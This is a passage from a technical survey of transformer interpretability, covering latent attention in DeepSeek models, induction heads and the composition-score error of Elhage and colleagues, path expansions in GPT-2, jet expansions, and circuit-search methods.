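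The results for token identity matter more for token-to-token tables. In the first layer, the probe on the latent vector was 93.5% as accurate as the one on the residual stream. This ratio fell to 35.2% by layer 20 and recovered to 84.1% in the last layer. A table built from embeddings assumes that a head responds to the identity of the token it attends to, but in the later middle layers much of that information is no longer linearly readable from the latent vector, which supplies the keys and values.

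The study also classified heads by their attention patterns. One head in layer 3 gave 97% of its attention to the previous token, although only a quarter of its coordinates rotate. The small rotary part can therefore probably dominate a head's attention, though by layer 3 the content part could also carry some positional information.

S and colleagues also found that, on average, 59 of the 128 dimensions of $W_D$ accounted for 99% of the matrix's squared singular values, which measure how strongly it amplifies different input directions. They infer that the latent vector is larger than necessary. The weights alone don't establish this, because a weakly amplified direction can still matter if the inputs are large in that direction or if a later matrix amplifies it.

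All these results come from one training run of one model, about 2,000 times smaller than DeepSeek-V2. There was no matching model with standard attention, so one cannot tell which results are due to the latent vector.

### Later models

DeepSeek-V3 and V3.2 keep multi-head latent attention, and GLM-4.7-Flash, from another Chinese developer, also uses it. *Vortex* (2026), a paper on faster attention for such models, describes computing attention scores from the compressed content and the separate rotary components together.

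*DeepSeek-V3.2* adds a step that chooses which tokens a position may attend to at all. A small component called the indexer scores every earlier token, and the main attention then covers only the 2,048 with the highest scores. The indexer's score is

$$I_{ij}=\sum_h w_{i,h}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(q_{i,h}\cdot k_j\right),$$

where the function ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero and the weights $w_{i,h}$ depend on the attending token. This is not a bilinear form, so no single weight product describes it. In a text of 100,000 tokens, a pair with a large cell in a content table gets no attention if the indexer leaves it out. DeepSeek trained the indexer to match the main attention summed over all heads, which should make such omissions rare for tokens that many heads attend to. A token that matters to only one head is more at risk.

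DeepSeek dropped the design in its 2026 models. The main difference, according to *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026), is that DeepSeek-V4 also merges neighbouring tokens into a shared entry, whereas latent attention shortens the vector stored for each token but still keeps roughly one entry per token. In the smaller version, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 20 of the 41 layers with global attention read entries that each summarise 128 tokens, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). For a text of a million tokens, the larger version needs a cache 10% the size of DeepSeek-V3.2's.

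*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the equations for an entry. Each token in the group contributes a vector $W_{KV}x_j$, and the model averages these with a separate set of weights for every coordinate. For the unrotated coordinates, a head's score for the whole entry is therefore proportional to

$$\sum_{j\in\text{group}}x_i^\top\,W_Q^\top\,\mathrm{diag}(w_j)\,W_{KV}\,x_j .$$

The averaging weights $w_j$ sit between the query and key matrices, where the rotation was before. They come from a softmax over the tokens in the group, so they depend on the text, and we can't merge the query and key matrices in advance. This is a bigger obstacle to a token-to-token table than rotation, which gives a fixed matrix for each offset. Even in a first layer, each score depends on a group of tokens rather than a pair. We can still read attention token by token only for the most recent tokens, which the model also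 keeps as separate entries in a sliding window.

In DeepSeek-V4, rotation also affects the output side. Each entry serves as both key and value, and the model rotates its last 64 coordinates by an angle that depends on the entry's position. The average that a head computes would then depend on absolute positions, so the model rotates the last 64 coordinates of the result back by the attending token's position. This leaves a rotation by the offset, so these coordinates' contribution to the output varies with distance. In all the other models with rotary embeddings discussed so far, the output-value tables were the same at every offset.

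The most recent version, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), reduces the global part of the cache to 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-V4-Flash needs. Some of its layers reuse entries from earlier layers. All global entries in the upper 20 of its 40 layers come from the residual stream after layer 20, but the queries still come from each layer's own input. In layer 35, for example, a query-key product would therefore compare the attending token's vector at that layer with the attended tokens' vectors from 15 layers earlier.

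## A two-layer attention-only model and its correction

After the first layer, a query-key table built from the embeddings covers only part of a head's score, because every head in an earlier layer adds terms. The smallest model in which this happens has two attention layers and no MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues analysed such a model and worked out which of its terms matter. They published a correction because a software error had distorted one of their diagrams.

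Like their equations, the ones below leave out LayerNorm's scales and the position vectors.

### The terms of the logits

With $a$ running over the 12 first-layer heads, the residual stream at position $i$ after the first layer is

$$x^1_i=W_E\,t_i+\sum_{a}\sum_{m\le i}A^a_{im}\,W^a_{OV}W_E\,t_m .$$

The 12 second-layer heads, $b$, read this sum and add their own outputs. Multiplying everything out gives

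$$\text{logits}_i=W_UW_E\,t_i+\sum_{h}\sum_{j}A^h_{ij}\left(W_UW^h_{OV}W_E\right)t_j+\sum_{a,b}\sum_{m}\left(A^bA^a\right)_{im}\left(W_UW^b_{OV}W^a_{OV}W_E\right)t_m ,$$

where $h$ runs over the heads of both layers. There is one direct term, 24 single-head terms and 144 two-head terms, for a total of 169. This is 13 times 13, because in each layer a route either skips the heads or passes through one of 12. The first 25 terms have the same form as in the one-layer model.

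The two-head terms arise through value composition, when a second-layer head's value matrix acts on the output of a first-layer head. Elhage and colleagues call each such pair a virtual attention head because, like an ordinary head, it has an output-value table and an attention pattern. The table is the fixed matrix $W_UW^b_{OV}W^a_{OV}W_E$. The pattern is the matrix product $A^bA^a$, whose rows again sum to one. If head $b$ splits its attention equally between positions 5 and 8, and head $a$ always attends to the previous token, the virtual head attends equally to positions 4 and 7. Two previous-token heads in a row make a virtual head that attends two tokens back. A virtual head has no query-key table of its own, and its pattern follows from the patterns of its two component heads.

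### The terms of an attention score

The logits formula takes the attention patterns as given. In the second layer they also depend on the first-layer heads, because head $b$ computes its score from two residual stream vectors:

$$s_{ij}=(x^1_i)^\top W^b_{QK}\,x^1_j .$$

Each vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of 12 heads, which makes 13 parts. The score of a single second-layer head therefore has another 169 terms.

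| Query side reads | Key side reads | Terms | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| embedding | embedding | 1 | no composition |
| an earlier head | embedding | 12 | query composition |
| embedding | an earlier head | 12 | key composition |
| an earlier head | an earlier head | 144 | both |

The second layer has 12 × 169 = 2,028 query-key tables, and the first layer has 12. With the 169 tables for the logits, the model has 2,209, compared with 25 for the one-layer model.

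A key-composition term that passes through the first-layer head $a$ is

$$\sum_{n\le j}A^a_{jn}\;t_i^\top\left(W_E^\top\,W^b_{QK}W^a_{OV}\,W_E\right)t_n .$$

The bracket is still a fixed token-to-token table that we can compute from the weights. But here we use it to compare the attending token with the tokens head $a$ attended to from position $j$, rather than with the token at $j$, and we have to run the model on a particular text to know which tokens those are. Query composition makes the same substitution on the attending side, and a term with both kinds of composition depends on two earlier attention patterns.

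These terms also can't act as separate heads, because the softmax combines all 169 of them before the head moves any information. Suppose one term adds 3 to a token's score. If the token was level with a single competitor, its attention rises from 50% to 95%. If it was 10 behind that competitor, its attention rises from 0.005% to 0.09%. How much a term changes the attention therefore depends on the other terms, which vary from text to text.

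Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, expands a two-layer model with one term per layer instead of one per head and counts ten kinds of route. Three have no composition, three have one kind (query, key or value), and four combine more than one. Taylor cautions that the expansion is not strictly true, because a nonlinear step such as the softmax doesn't act on each part of its input independently. But as in the one-layer model, the expansion is exact for the attention scores and, when the recorded attention patterns are used, for the logits.

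### Induction heads

In the two-layer model, several second-layer heads use key composition to attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the present token. Elhage and colleagues call these induction heads. For example, if a text contains "the quick brown fox jumps" and later "the quick brown", the heads attend from the second "brown" to "fox" and raise the logit of "fox". If the present token has not occurred before, they attend to a special token at the start of the text and do nothing.

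The plain embedding-to-embedding table of an induction head has a cell for "brown" attending to "fox", but this cell holds the same number in every text. In a text about a brown bear, the head has to attend to "bear" instead, and a fixed table can't represent that change. Large numbers on the diagonal wouldn't help either, because they would make the head attend to the earlier "brown" and copy "brown".

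The term that does the work is a key-composition term with a first-layer head that attends to the previous token. At the position of "fox", this head writes information about "brown" into the residual stream, where the induction head's key matrix reads it. If the previous-token head attends only to position $j-1$, the term reduces to

$$t_i^\top\left(W_E^\top\,W^b_{QK}W^a_{OV}\,W_E\right)t_{j-1} .$$

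For "fox", this is the cell in row "brown" and column "brown" of the composed table. Large values on the table's diagonal make the head attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token.

In the model Elhage and colleagues studied, the first-layer head attends mainly to the previous token and somewhat to the present token and the one two back. Suppose these weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the composed table has 10 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. From the second "brown", the earlier tokens "fox", "brown" and "jumps" score 7, 2 and 1, so "fox" gets about 99% of the attention that goes to these three. If the first-layer head divided its attention evenly over its three tokens, all three scores would be 3.3 and the induction head could no longer single out "fox", even though its own weights had not changed.

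The most convincing evidence for this account comes from running the model. Elhage and colleagues gave it sequences of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right tokens. Random tokens have no associations that a fixed table of pairs could have stored, so the heads must match on earlier occurrences.

The weights also support this account. An induction head needs an output-value table that copies and a composed query-key table that matches equal tokens. All the induction heads scored extremely high on both by the eigenvalue measure used for copying in the one-layer model. Elhage and colleagues considered whether this was circular, since they had picked these heads for their strong key composition, but answered that a large composed matrix could just as well have had negative eigenvalues.

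The previous-token head's tables are also misleading when read alone. The head's output-value table describes its direct effect on the logits, but it contributes to induction through another head's keys.

Taylor built a toy induction head by hand, with an identity matrix for the matching and a previous-token pattern for the shift. It produced the expected attention pattern on six random vectors repeated three times. It contains only the one term, and Taylor points out that a trained model's weights would also have to suppress the others. Trained induction heads can be more complicated. In some two-layer models, a first-layer head attends a little further back than the previous token, which presumably lets an induction head match two preceding tokens instead of one. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes tests on another two-layer attention-only model, starting from a simple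 hypothesis like the one above. The tests could validate claims about which parts of the model are important, but they did not lead to a hypothesis that was fully specific or fully understandable to a human.

### How to drop most of the terms

Nobody could inspect 2,209 tables of 2.5 billion cells each, so Elhage and colleagues needed a way to find the terms that matter. They defined a composition score for every pair of a first-layer and a second-layer head. For key composition it is

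$$\frac{\lVert W^b_{QK}\,W^a_{OV}\rVert_F}{\lVert W^b_{QK}\rVert_F\;\lVert W^a_{OV}\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert M\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of $M$. For query composition one transposes $W^b_{QK}$, and for value composition one puts $W^b_{OV}$ in its place. The score is high if head $b$ reads strongly from the directions that head $a$ writes to, and zero if the two don't overlap at all. For random matrices with 768 dimensions, it is about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. Elhage and colleagues subtracted the value expected for random matrices, so that only unusually strong composition stood out.

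In the diagram as first published, the only significant composition was key composition, and all of it involved a single first-layer head, the previous-token head. The remaining second-layer heads seemed to be additional skip-trigram heads, much like those in a one-layer model. On this reading, nearly all the composed terms could be dropped.

A low score for every virtual head doesn't guarantee that all 144 are unimportant together. Elhage and colleagues therefore measured their total effect with an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a model and records how much worse it predicts. No single internal vector corresponds to "all two-head terms", so they ran the model several times:

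1. They ran it normally and saved all attention patterns.
2. They ran it again with the saved patterns. Each head computed its output from the stream it received, but the model saved this output and added zeros to the stream instead. Only the direct term reached the logits.
3. They ran it with the saved patterns once more, this time adding the outputs saved in the second run. The heads had computed those from embeddings alone, so the logits now contained the direct term and the 24 single-head terms. The model again saved the new outputs, which in the second layer now included the effect of the first.
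4. Adding these outputs in a further run brought in the two-head terms, which restored the full model.

The drop in loss from one run to the next gives the marginal effect of each order of terms. The two-head terms had a fairly small effect, and among the single-head terms, the second-layer ones mattered most. For the logits, one can therefore drop the two-head terms, which leaves 25 tables instead of 169, and concentrate on the direct term and the second-layer heads.

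This result doesn't measure query and key composition, because all the runs used attention patterns saved from the intact model, in which the second-layer heads had already used the first layer's output to decide where to attend. Even induction counts as a single-head effect here. The induction head attends to "fox" and copies its embedding straight to the logits, while the previous-token head's contribution is hidden in the saved pattern. Concluding from the ablation that composition hardly matters would therefore mean overlooking the model's most interesting mechanism.

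Elhage and colleagues mention that variants of the procedure could isolate query or key composition, but report no such experiment. The composition score was their main evidence for dropping nearly all of the 2,028 second-layer score terms.

### The correction

After publication, Elhage and colleagues discovered that the composition diagram was wrong. Chris Olah, one of the authors, explained the error in a note added to the paper. A 768 by 768 weight product is slow to handle, so they had written a software library that keeps such products as chains of smaller matrices and reorders the chains to save time. This works for the eigenvalues used to detect copying, and for the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The library applied the same shortcut to the Frobenius norm, where it is invalid. Take

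$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $AB$ is zero and has norm 0, whereas $BA$ equals $A$ and has norm 1.

For key composition, the library should have computed the norm of $W_Q^\top W_K W_O W_V$, with the first two matrices from the later head and the last two from the earlier one. It instead computed the norm of $W_K W_O W_V W_Q^\top$ or of $W_V W_Q^\top W_K W_O$. Both contain the factor $W_V W_Q^\top$, which compares what the earlier head reads as its value with what the later head reads as its query. These should agree in an induction circuit, since both concern a token's identity. The faulty calculation therefore gave very high values for induction and filtered out other kinds of composition.

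In the corrected diagram, key composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is more composition than the original showed. The main addition is a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, which two of the induction heads also rely on, so the original statement that only one first-layer head takes part in significant composition was false. Only this diagram used the faulty calculation, so the ablation, the eigenvalues and the tests on random tokens were unaffected.

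The faulty numbers were hard to recognise as wrong because they agreed with the theory. They showed one previous-token head connected to a few induction heads, and other experiments confirmed that this connection was real. But those experiments could not reveal that the numbers had left out other connections. A summary statistic used to discard terms needs a separate check on the discarded terms, such as an ablation of key composition.

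### How well the score works when computed correctly

Even without the software error, the composition score has weaknesses. *formalizing composition*, a forum post on the mathematics of such measures, presents it as only the first candidate. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, criticise it for favouring directions that the matrices amplify strongly. Two heads that share all 64 of their dimensions and use each equally score only $1/\sqrt{64}$, or 0.125, while two heads that each have one dominant direction score close to 1 if those directions coincide. The score also depends on how the weights are written down. Rescaling the coordinates of the residual stream in one head and undoing this in the next leaves the product unchanged but changes the norms in the denominator. For models with LayerNorm,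 folding the gains into the weights first generally changes the score too.

Their alternative, the projection kernel, measures how much the space that one head writes to overlaps with the space that another reads from. They compared both measures on a two-layer attention-only model with two previous-token heads. The projection kernel was large for the two pairs that combine a previous-token head with the strongest induction head, and small for all other pairs. The composition score was large for only one of these two pairs and relatively high for many others. However, the projection kernel has the opposite weakness, because it counts all directions equally, even those that a head barely uses.

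The score can still be informative in small models. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked it during the training of a model with two previous-token heads and two induction heads. In the later stages, the induction heads' key-composition scores dropped for first-layer heads other than the previous-token heads, as expected if the circuit was becoming more specialised.

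The composition score works much less well in GPT-2 Small. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) computed it in *Talking Heads* for pairs of heads that earlier experiments had shown to interact, and these pairs did not reliably score higher than random ones. They got better results by splitting each head's 768 by 768 matrix product into a sum of 64 simple parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction, and scoring each part separately. For one pair of heads in layers 8 and 9, a single part scored five standard deviations above the average of all 64. Deleting the highest-scoring part of such a head generally weakened its effect on the later head's attention by 7 to 14%, so these parts do carry information that the model uses. The method worked for query and value composition, but not for key composition between previous-token heads and induction heads, the kind that matters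 most in the two-layer model.

A norm also gives weight to connections that never matter on real text. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a research note from Anthropic, examines this in a one-layer model that has an MLP layer but no normalisation. The largest cell for the token "IN" in the direct table raises the logit of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Such cells exist because thousands of tokens have to share 256 dimensions. For "IN", the size of a cell was only weakly related to whether it improved the model's predictions, though in some other parts of the model the largest entries were also useful. Across all the model's weight products, deleting the 70% of entries with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01. To identify these entries, the researchers had to measure each one's effect on about 537 million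 tokens of text.

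## Counting paths in a model the size of GPT-2

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Without its MLP layers, we could expand it in the same way as the two-layer model, but the number of terms grows exponentially with depth. As before, a path has 13 options in each layer, one of the 12 heads or none, so the number of terms in the logits is

$$13^{12}=23{,}298{,}085{,}122{,}481\approx 2.3\times10^{13}.$$

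Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) prove in *Attention is not all you need* that this expansion holds for attention-only networks of any depth. Every path still has its own fixed token-to-token table, but reading all the tables at one second each would take about 740,000 years.

A single attention score can have far more terms than that. A head in the last layer reads a residual stream with $13^{11}$ parts, and its score pairs every query-side part with every key-side part. This gives $13^{22}$, or about $3.2\times10^{24}$, query-key tables for one head, compared with 169 for a head in the second layer. LayerNorm doesn't change these counts, but it multiplies each term by a factor that varies with the text.

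### Most paths pass through nearly every layer

A path through $l$ heads uses $l$ of the 12 layers and one of the 12 heads in each, so the formula of Dong and colleagues gives $\binom{12}{l}12^l$ such paths.

| Heads on the path | Number of paths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | |
| 1 | 144 | |
| 2 | 9,504 | |
| 3 | 380,160 | 0.000002% |
| 4 to 8 | $2.4\times10^{11}$ | 1.0% |
| 9 | $1.1\times10^{12}$ | 4.9% |
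| 10 | $4.1\times10^{12}$ | 17.5% |
| 11 | $8.9\times10^{12}$ | 38.3% |
| 12 | $8.9\times10^{12}$ | 38.3% |

The average path passes through 11.1 heads. Only 9,649 paths pass through two heads or fewer, which is about one in 2.4 billion.

These numbers don't measure how much each group contributes to the prediction. Suppose every head's output is 5% as long as the vector it reads, so that a path through $l$ heads contributes a vector $0.05^l$ times as long as the embedding. If the contributions of all paths with the same number of heads pointed in the same direction, the one-head paths would add up to 7.2 times the length of the embedding, and the four-head paths, which have the largest total, to 64 times. If the contributions pointed in unrelated directions, they would mostly cancel, and the totals would be about 0.6 times the length of the embedding for one-head paths, 0.24 for two-head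 paths and 0.08 for three-head paths. How much each group matters therefore depends on how its contributions combine, which can only be determined from the trained model.

Dong and colleagues give a reason to expect long paths to contribute little. Every attention pattern averages over positions, and after many averages all positions hold nearly the same vector. They prove that a stack of attention layers without skip connections (which let a path bypass a layer) approaches this state extremely fast if the weights are small enough. They observed the same convergence when they removed the skip connections from BERT and two related language models.

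They also tested paths in small networks with six layers and two or three heads per layer. The three tasks were memorising random labels for the tokens of English sentences, sorting letters, and deciding which points in a set lie on its outer boundary. After training, they randomly sampled paths of a given length and made predictions using only the sum of those paths' outputs. Paths that pass through one head reached accuracies above 80%, 60% and 65% on the three tasks, respectively, while long paths did little better than guessing. In the two-head networks, only 12 of the 729 paths pass through exactly one head.

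Treating a network as a collection of paths is older than transformers. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) reports that deleting layers from networks with skip connections only modestly affected their performance, and that only the short paths contribute gradient during training.

This is encouraging but limited evidence for a weight reading. A random sample can miss a few long paths that matter, and GPT-2 Small has twelve layers, not six. The attention patterns along a short path also come from the full network, so longer paths may have shaped them. For example, an induction head affects the logits through a one-head path, but where it attends depends on an earlier head. Even if short paths dominate the logits, there are still $3.2\times10^{24}$ score terms to account for.

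### About 29,000 direct connections

The number of direct connections between components is much smaller. Each head has three inputs, for its query, key and value. In layer $l$, each of these inputs reads the embedding and the $12(l-1)$ heads before it. The unembedding reads the embedding and all 144 heads. The total is

$$3\cdot12\cdot\sum_{l=1}^{12}\bigl(1+12(l-1)\bigr)+145=29{,}089 .$$

This number grows only with the square of the depth. Doubling the model to 24 layers would raise it to about 120,000, while the number of logit paths would rise to $5.4\times10^{26}$. Including GPT-2 Small's MLP layers in the same count gives 32,491 connections.

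A connection is less specific than a path, because many paths share it. The connection from a head in layer 6 to the value input of a head in layer 7 lies on $13^{10}$ logit paths, about 138 billion, and cutting it removes them all. Knowing which connections matter is also not enough to identify which paths matter. Suppose head B passes head A's output to head D, and passes information from the embedding to head C. The connections from A to B and from B to C both matter, but the path from A through B to C carries nothing useful.

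### MLP layers end the exact expansion

All the path counts assume that a layer's response to a sum is the sum of its responses to the parts. This is true for attention layers once the attention patterns are fixed, but not for MLP layers. For example, if a neuron that replaces negative inputs with zero receives 3 from one path and −2 from another, it outputs 1. Treating the paths separately would give 3 and 0, which add up to 3.

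*Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares residual networks with linear and nonlinear blocks. If all $L$ blocks were linear, the network would split exactly into $2^L$ paths. With nonlinear blocks, the exact sum has only $L + 1$ terms, one for the embedding and one for each block. GPT-2 Small has 24 blocks, counting each attention layer and each MLP layer as one block. It would have about 16.8 million paths if those blocks were linear, but the real model has only 25 exact terms, or 157 if we list the heads separately. Most of these terms depend on everything that earlier layers computed, so they have no token-to-token table.

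One could record the ratio of each neuron's output to its input on a given text, as one records attention patterns. The MLP layers would then act as linear maps, and the path expansion would be exact again, but only for that text.

### Jet expansions

Chen and colleagues recover path terms for nonlinear blocks by approximating the blocks with Taylor series. A Taylor series approximates a function near a chosen point, called the centre, using the function's value and derivatives there. A jet is the same approximation treated as a function of its centre, so one can carry it through the network without fixing an input.

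When a block $f$ reads the sum of two parts $a$ and $b$, the method approximates $f$ once around each part and takes a weighted average. At order zero, which uses no derivatives, this means

$$f(a+b)=w_1f(a)+w_2f(b)+\text{remainder},\qquad w_1+w_2=1 .$$

For $f(x)=x^2$ with $a=3$ and $b=1$, the true value of $f(a+b)$ is 16. At order zero with equal weights, the two terms are 4.5 and 0.5, and the remainder is 11. At order one, the tangent at 3 gives 15 and the tangent at 1 gives 7, so the terms are 7.5 and 3.5 and the remainder is 5. However, each tangent is evaluated at the whole sum, so the term for $a$ now depends on $b$ as well. The weights can also be chosen freely. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 are just as valid, and they give order-zero terms of 8.1 and 0.1.

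In a network with two blocks, the second block reads the embedding plus the first block's output. Expanding the second block around each of these separately gives one term for the path through the second block alone and one for the path through both blocks. Expanding the final normalisation in the same way gives four paths in total from input to logits. With $L$ blocks, the same procedure gives $2^L$ paths and a remainder.

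The terms and the remainder together equal the model's output exactly, however large the remainder is. Chen and colleagues warn that the remainder generally doesn't vanish at higher orders, and they describe the expansions as ways to rewrite a model rather than approximations of it. The remainder's size has to be measured case by case. For several GPT models, they compared the expansion's logits with the model's own on 100 sentences and found cosine similarities close to 1.

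That result is weaker than it sounds because two sets of logits can point in similar directions, and so have a high cosine similarity, but predict different tokens. For example, logits of (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a similarity of 0.995. The comparison also covered expansions around whole layers' outputs, computed on actual sentences, not the tables that the method produces without text.

Those tables are the closest thing to reading a full transformer from its weights. A path that avoids attention depends only on the current token, so one can compute its output for the whole vocabulary. This works even for a path through an MLP layer, which can't be written as a product of weight matrices. In OLMo-7B, the table for one early MLP layer shows that it promotes the ending "-ing" after the current token. In Llama-2-7B, two MLP layers seem to do this together. When Chen and colleagues removed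 such layers, the logits for these endings fell, which supports the tables. But the tables are computed by giving the MLP layer only the embedding, whereas in the running model it also receives the output of earlier layers.

For paths through one first-layer attention head, the method gives patterns over three tokens, similar to the skip-trigrams of the one-layer model. One head in OLMo-7B promotes "purposes" after "for" and "use", and another completes dates. Removing four such heads lowered the relevant logits, as expected, by 0.157, 0.0093, 0.0019 and 0.0001, but the last three changes are tiny. Chen and colleagues suggest that other components have the same function and that they missed some paths in their selection. They also left out position. Both models use rotary embeddings, so a query-key product computed without the rotations gives only the table for offset zero.

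We can use the two-token tables to compare models that share a vocabulary. On a test of toxic output, Llama-2-7B scored 21.25 and Llama-2-7B-Chat, a version fine-tuned with human feedback, scored 0. Yet the probability that the tables give to toxic word pairs fell only from 0.03445 to 0.03377. Chen and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model still contains the toxic knowledge, and with the hardest prompts it did produce toxic text 84% of the time, compared with 88% for the original. However, we would also expect the table to change little if fine-tuning had mainly altered the paths that the table omits.

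### Searching for connections on chosen prompts

Most researchers choose a task and collect prompts for it instead of listing paths. They then search for a small set of connections that is enough for the model to perform the task. They call this set a circuit, which is a broader use of the word than in "QK circuit".

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main search methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the result by more than a threshold. Edge attribution patching is much faster because it estimates the effect of every connection from gradients. Edge Pruning learns which connections to switch off by gradient descent. In all three, a removed connection still carries a substitute vector, taken from other prompts or from an average. DiscoGP is stricter and sets removed connections to zero, so the circuit has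 to work on its own.

All these methods require running the model on chosen text. A search on prompts about people's names will not find the head that completes "Knesset", because none of the prompts uses that head. The resulting circuit describes what the model does on prompts like the chosen ones. A weight product doesn't depend on the choice of prompts, but it doesn't show which of its cells ever matter.

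### A model with 23 connections

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) carried out such a search in a model small enough to follow completely. It has two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP, and predicts the next symbol in sequences over ten symbols. Each training sequence comes from one of $K$ Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. The model can predict well either by counting which symbol has followed which in the present sequence, or by identifying the chain and using the probabilities it has memorised.

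Treating each attention or MLP layer as one unit gives 15 connections. Gibson and colleagues then separated the query and key inputs and split the second head's output into the parts that come from the embedding, the first head and the first MLP layer, bringing the total to 23. The split is exact when attention patterns and normalisation scales are held at their recorded values, because the head's output is then linear in its inputs. They expanded paths where the model is linear and counted connections elsewhere.

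They ran the model on 512 sequences and saved the vector that each connection carried. Then, one connection at a time, they replaced the vector with its average over the sequences, measured how much the predictions changed, and kept the connection if the change was above a fixed threshold. Finally, they removed all the other connections at once and tested whether adding or deleting individual connections helped.

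The last step changed three of the four circuits they traced. In the circuit that counts which symbol follows which, one connection that had passed the threshold was unnecessary, and adding one that had failed improved the circuit significantly. Testing connections one at a time can miss such cases because the rest of the model may compensate for the missing one. Even 23 connections have 8.4 million possible subsets, so this search did not cover them all.

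The model trained on 1,024 chains learned to count, using an induction head. The head's queries, keys and values came mainly through the first MLP layer, so a table built from embeddings and attention weights alone would miss most of the mechanism. The model trained on 32 chains memorised them. Its first head finds the previous symbol, its first MLP layer encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols, and its second head averages these codes over the whole sequence. The second MLP layer combines the average with the current symbol to recall the right probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues copied the average from a sequence of chain B into a sequence of chain A, the model predicted according to chain B.

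This mechanism needs the nonlinear step. If the code for a pair were a sum of one vector for each symbol, the average code would depend only on how often each symbol occurs, not on which symbol follows which. So a sum of linear paths through these layers could not reproduce the mechanism, however many paths it included.

For the counting strategy, Gibson and colleagues could return to an explicit path sum. They built a simplified attention-only model with four logit paths. The symbol-dependent part of the second head's score also has four terms: no composition, query composition, key composition, and both query and key composition. During training, only the key-composition term grew, together with the first head's attention to the previous symbol, while the other three terms stayed at zero. The model learned to count just as the full one had.

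### Two circuits that share 4% of their connections

A circuit would be a good substitute for the full list of paths if each task had only one circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues searched GPT-2 Small for several circuits that perform the indirect object identification task. After finding one, they repeated the search with a penalty on the connections that circuit used.

They obtained two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the model's total. With all other connections set to zero, both circuits ranked the correct name above the incorrect one in every test prompt. The circuits share only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either one. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. As they collected 20 good circuits, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a circuit with only three connections, and the search still found other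 good circuits when they excluded any one of the three.

They conclude that the model normally performs the task through many mechanisms that share few connections, rather than relying on backups that take over after damage. Another of their results casts some doubt on this. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. The second circuit works when almost everything else is switched off, but not when most of the rest of the model is running.

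Part of the variety may therefore come from the search, which can switch 32,491 connections on or off and optimises for a network state that never occurs in normal use. The test is also narrow, because a circuit passes if it ranks one name above another, even if its other predictions are bad. Either way, more than one circuit may pass the usual tests, so we can't treat a circuit that passes as a list of the paths that matter.

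### Circuits that recur in every task

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested whether circuits stay the same from prompt to prompt and differ between tasks. It studied five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families on six tasks, including addition, the name task and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, Li and Subramani selected the 10% of attention heads and MLP layers with the highest estimated effect. A task's circuit was the set of components selected for at least half of its prompts.

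With a refined version of edge attribution patching, a median of 88.6% of each prompt's components belonged to the task's circuit, so the circuits were consistent. But they were not specific to their tasks, since removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With relevance patching, the difference was 5.4 points.

Using single neurons instead of whole components reversed the result. Removing a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task far more than removing another task's neurons did. But the selected neurons varied so much between prompts that the common ones made up only 3.9% of a typical prompt's selection.

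The choice of method also affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of the components that appeared in either, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. A head's absence from a published circuit is therefore weak evidence that its weight tables are irrelevant to the task.

Much of the overlap between tasks comes from MLP layers, which made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits that the first method found in the two Gemma 2 models. The exact path expansion has no terms for these layers.

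## Two recent methods that keep the query-key product under rotary encodings

A circuit search can show that a head matters for a task, but it doesn't explain why the head attends to one token rather than another. Three methods from 2026, all applied to models with rotary embeddings, look for the explanation in the query-key interaction. Parameter decomposition describes this interaction in terms of components learned from the model's weights, ACC++ in terms of the vectors that earlier layers write on a particular text, and contrastive covariances in terms of features that a researcher chooses beforehand. None of the three uses a table with vocabulary tokens as its rows and columns.

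### Splitting the weights of a small model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, study a language model with 67 million parameters. It has four layers, each with six attention heads of 128 coordinates and an MLP, and it uses RMSNorm and RoPE. They write each of its 24 attention and MLP weight matrices as a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder:

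$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^\top+\Delta .$$

Each piece, or component, reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. Given an input $x$, it outputs $u_c$ multiplied by the number $v_c\cdot x$, which is the component's activation. A matrix can have more components than rows or columns.

There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this. Bushnaq and colleagues look for a split in which the model needs only a few components at any one position. A second neural network estimates each component's importance at each position in a text. Training then weakens or removes the components with low estimates, both in random combinations and in combinations chosen to change the model's predictions the most, and penalises any resulting change in those predictions.

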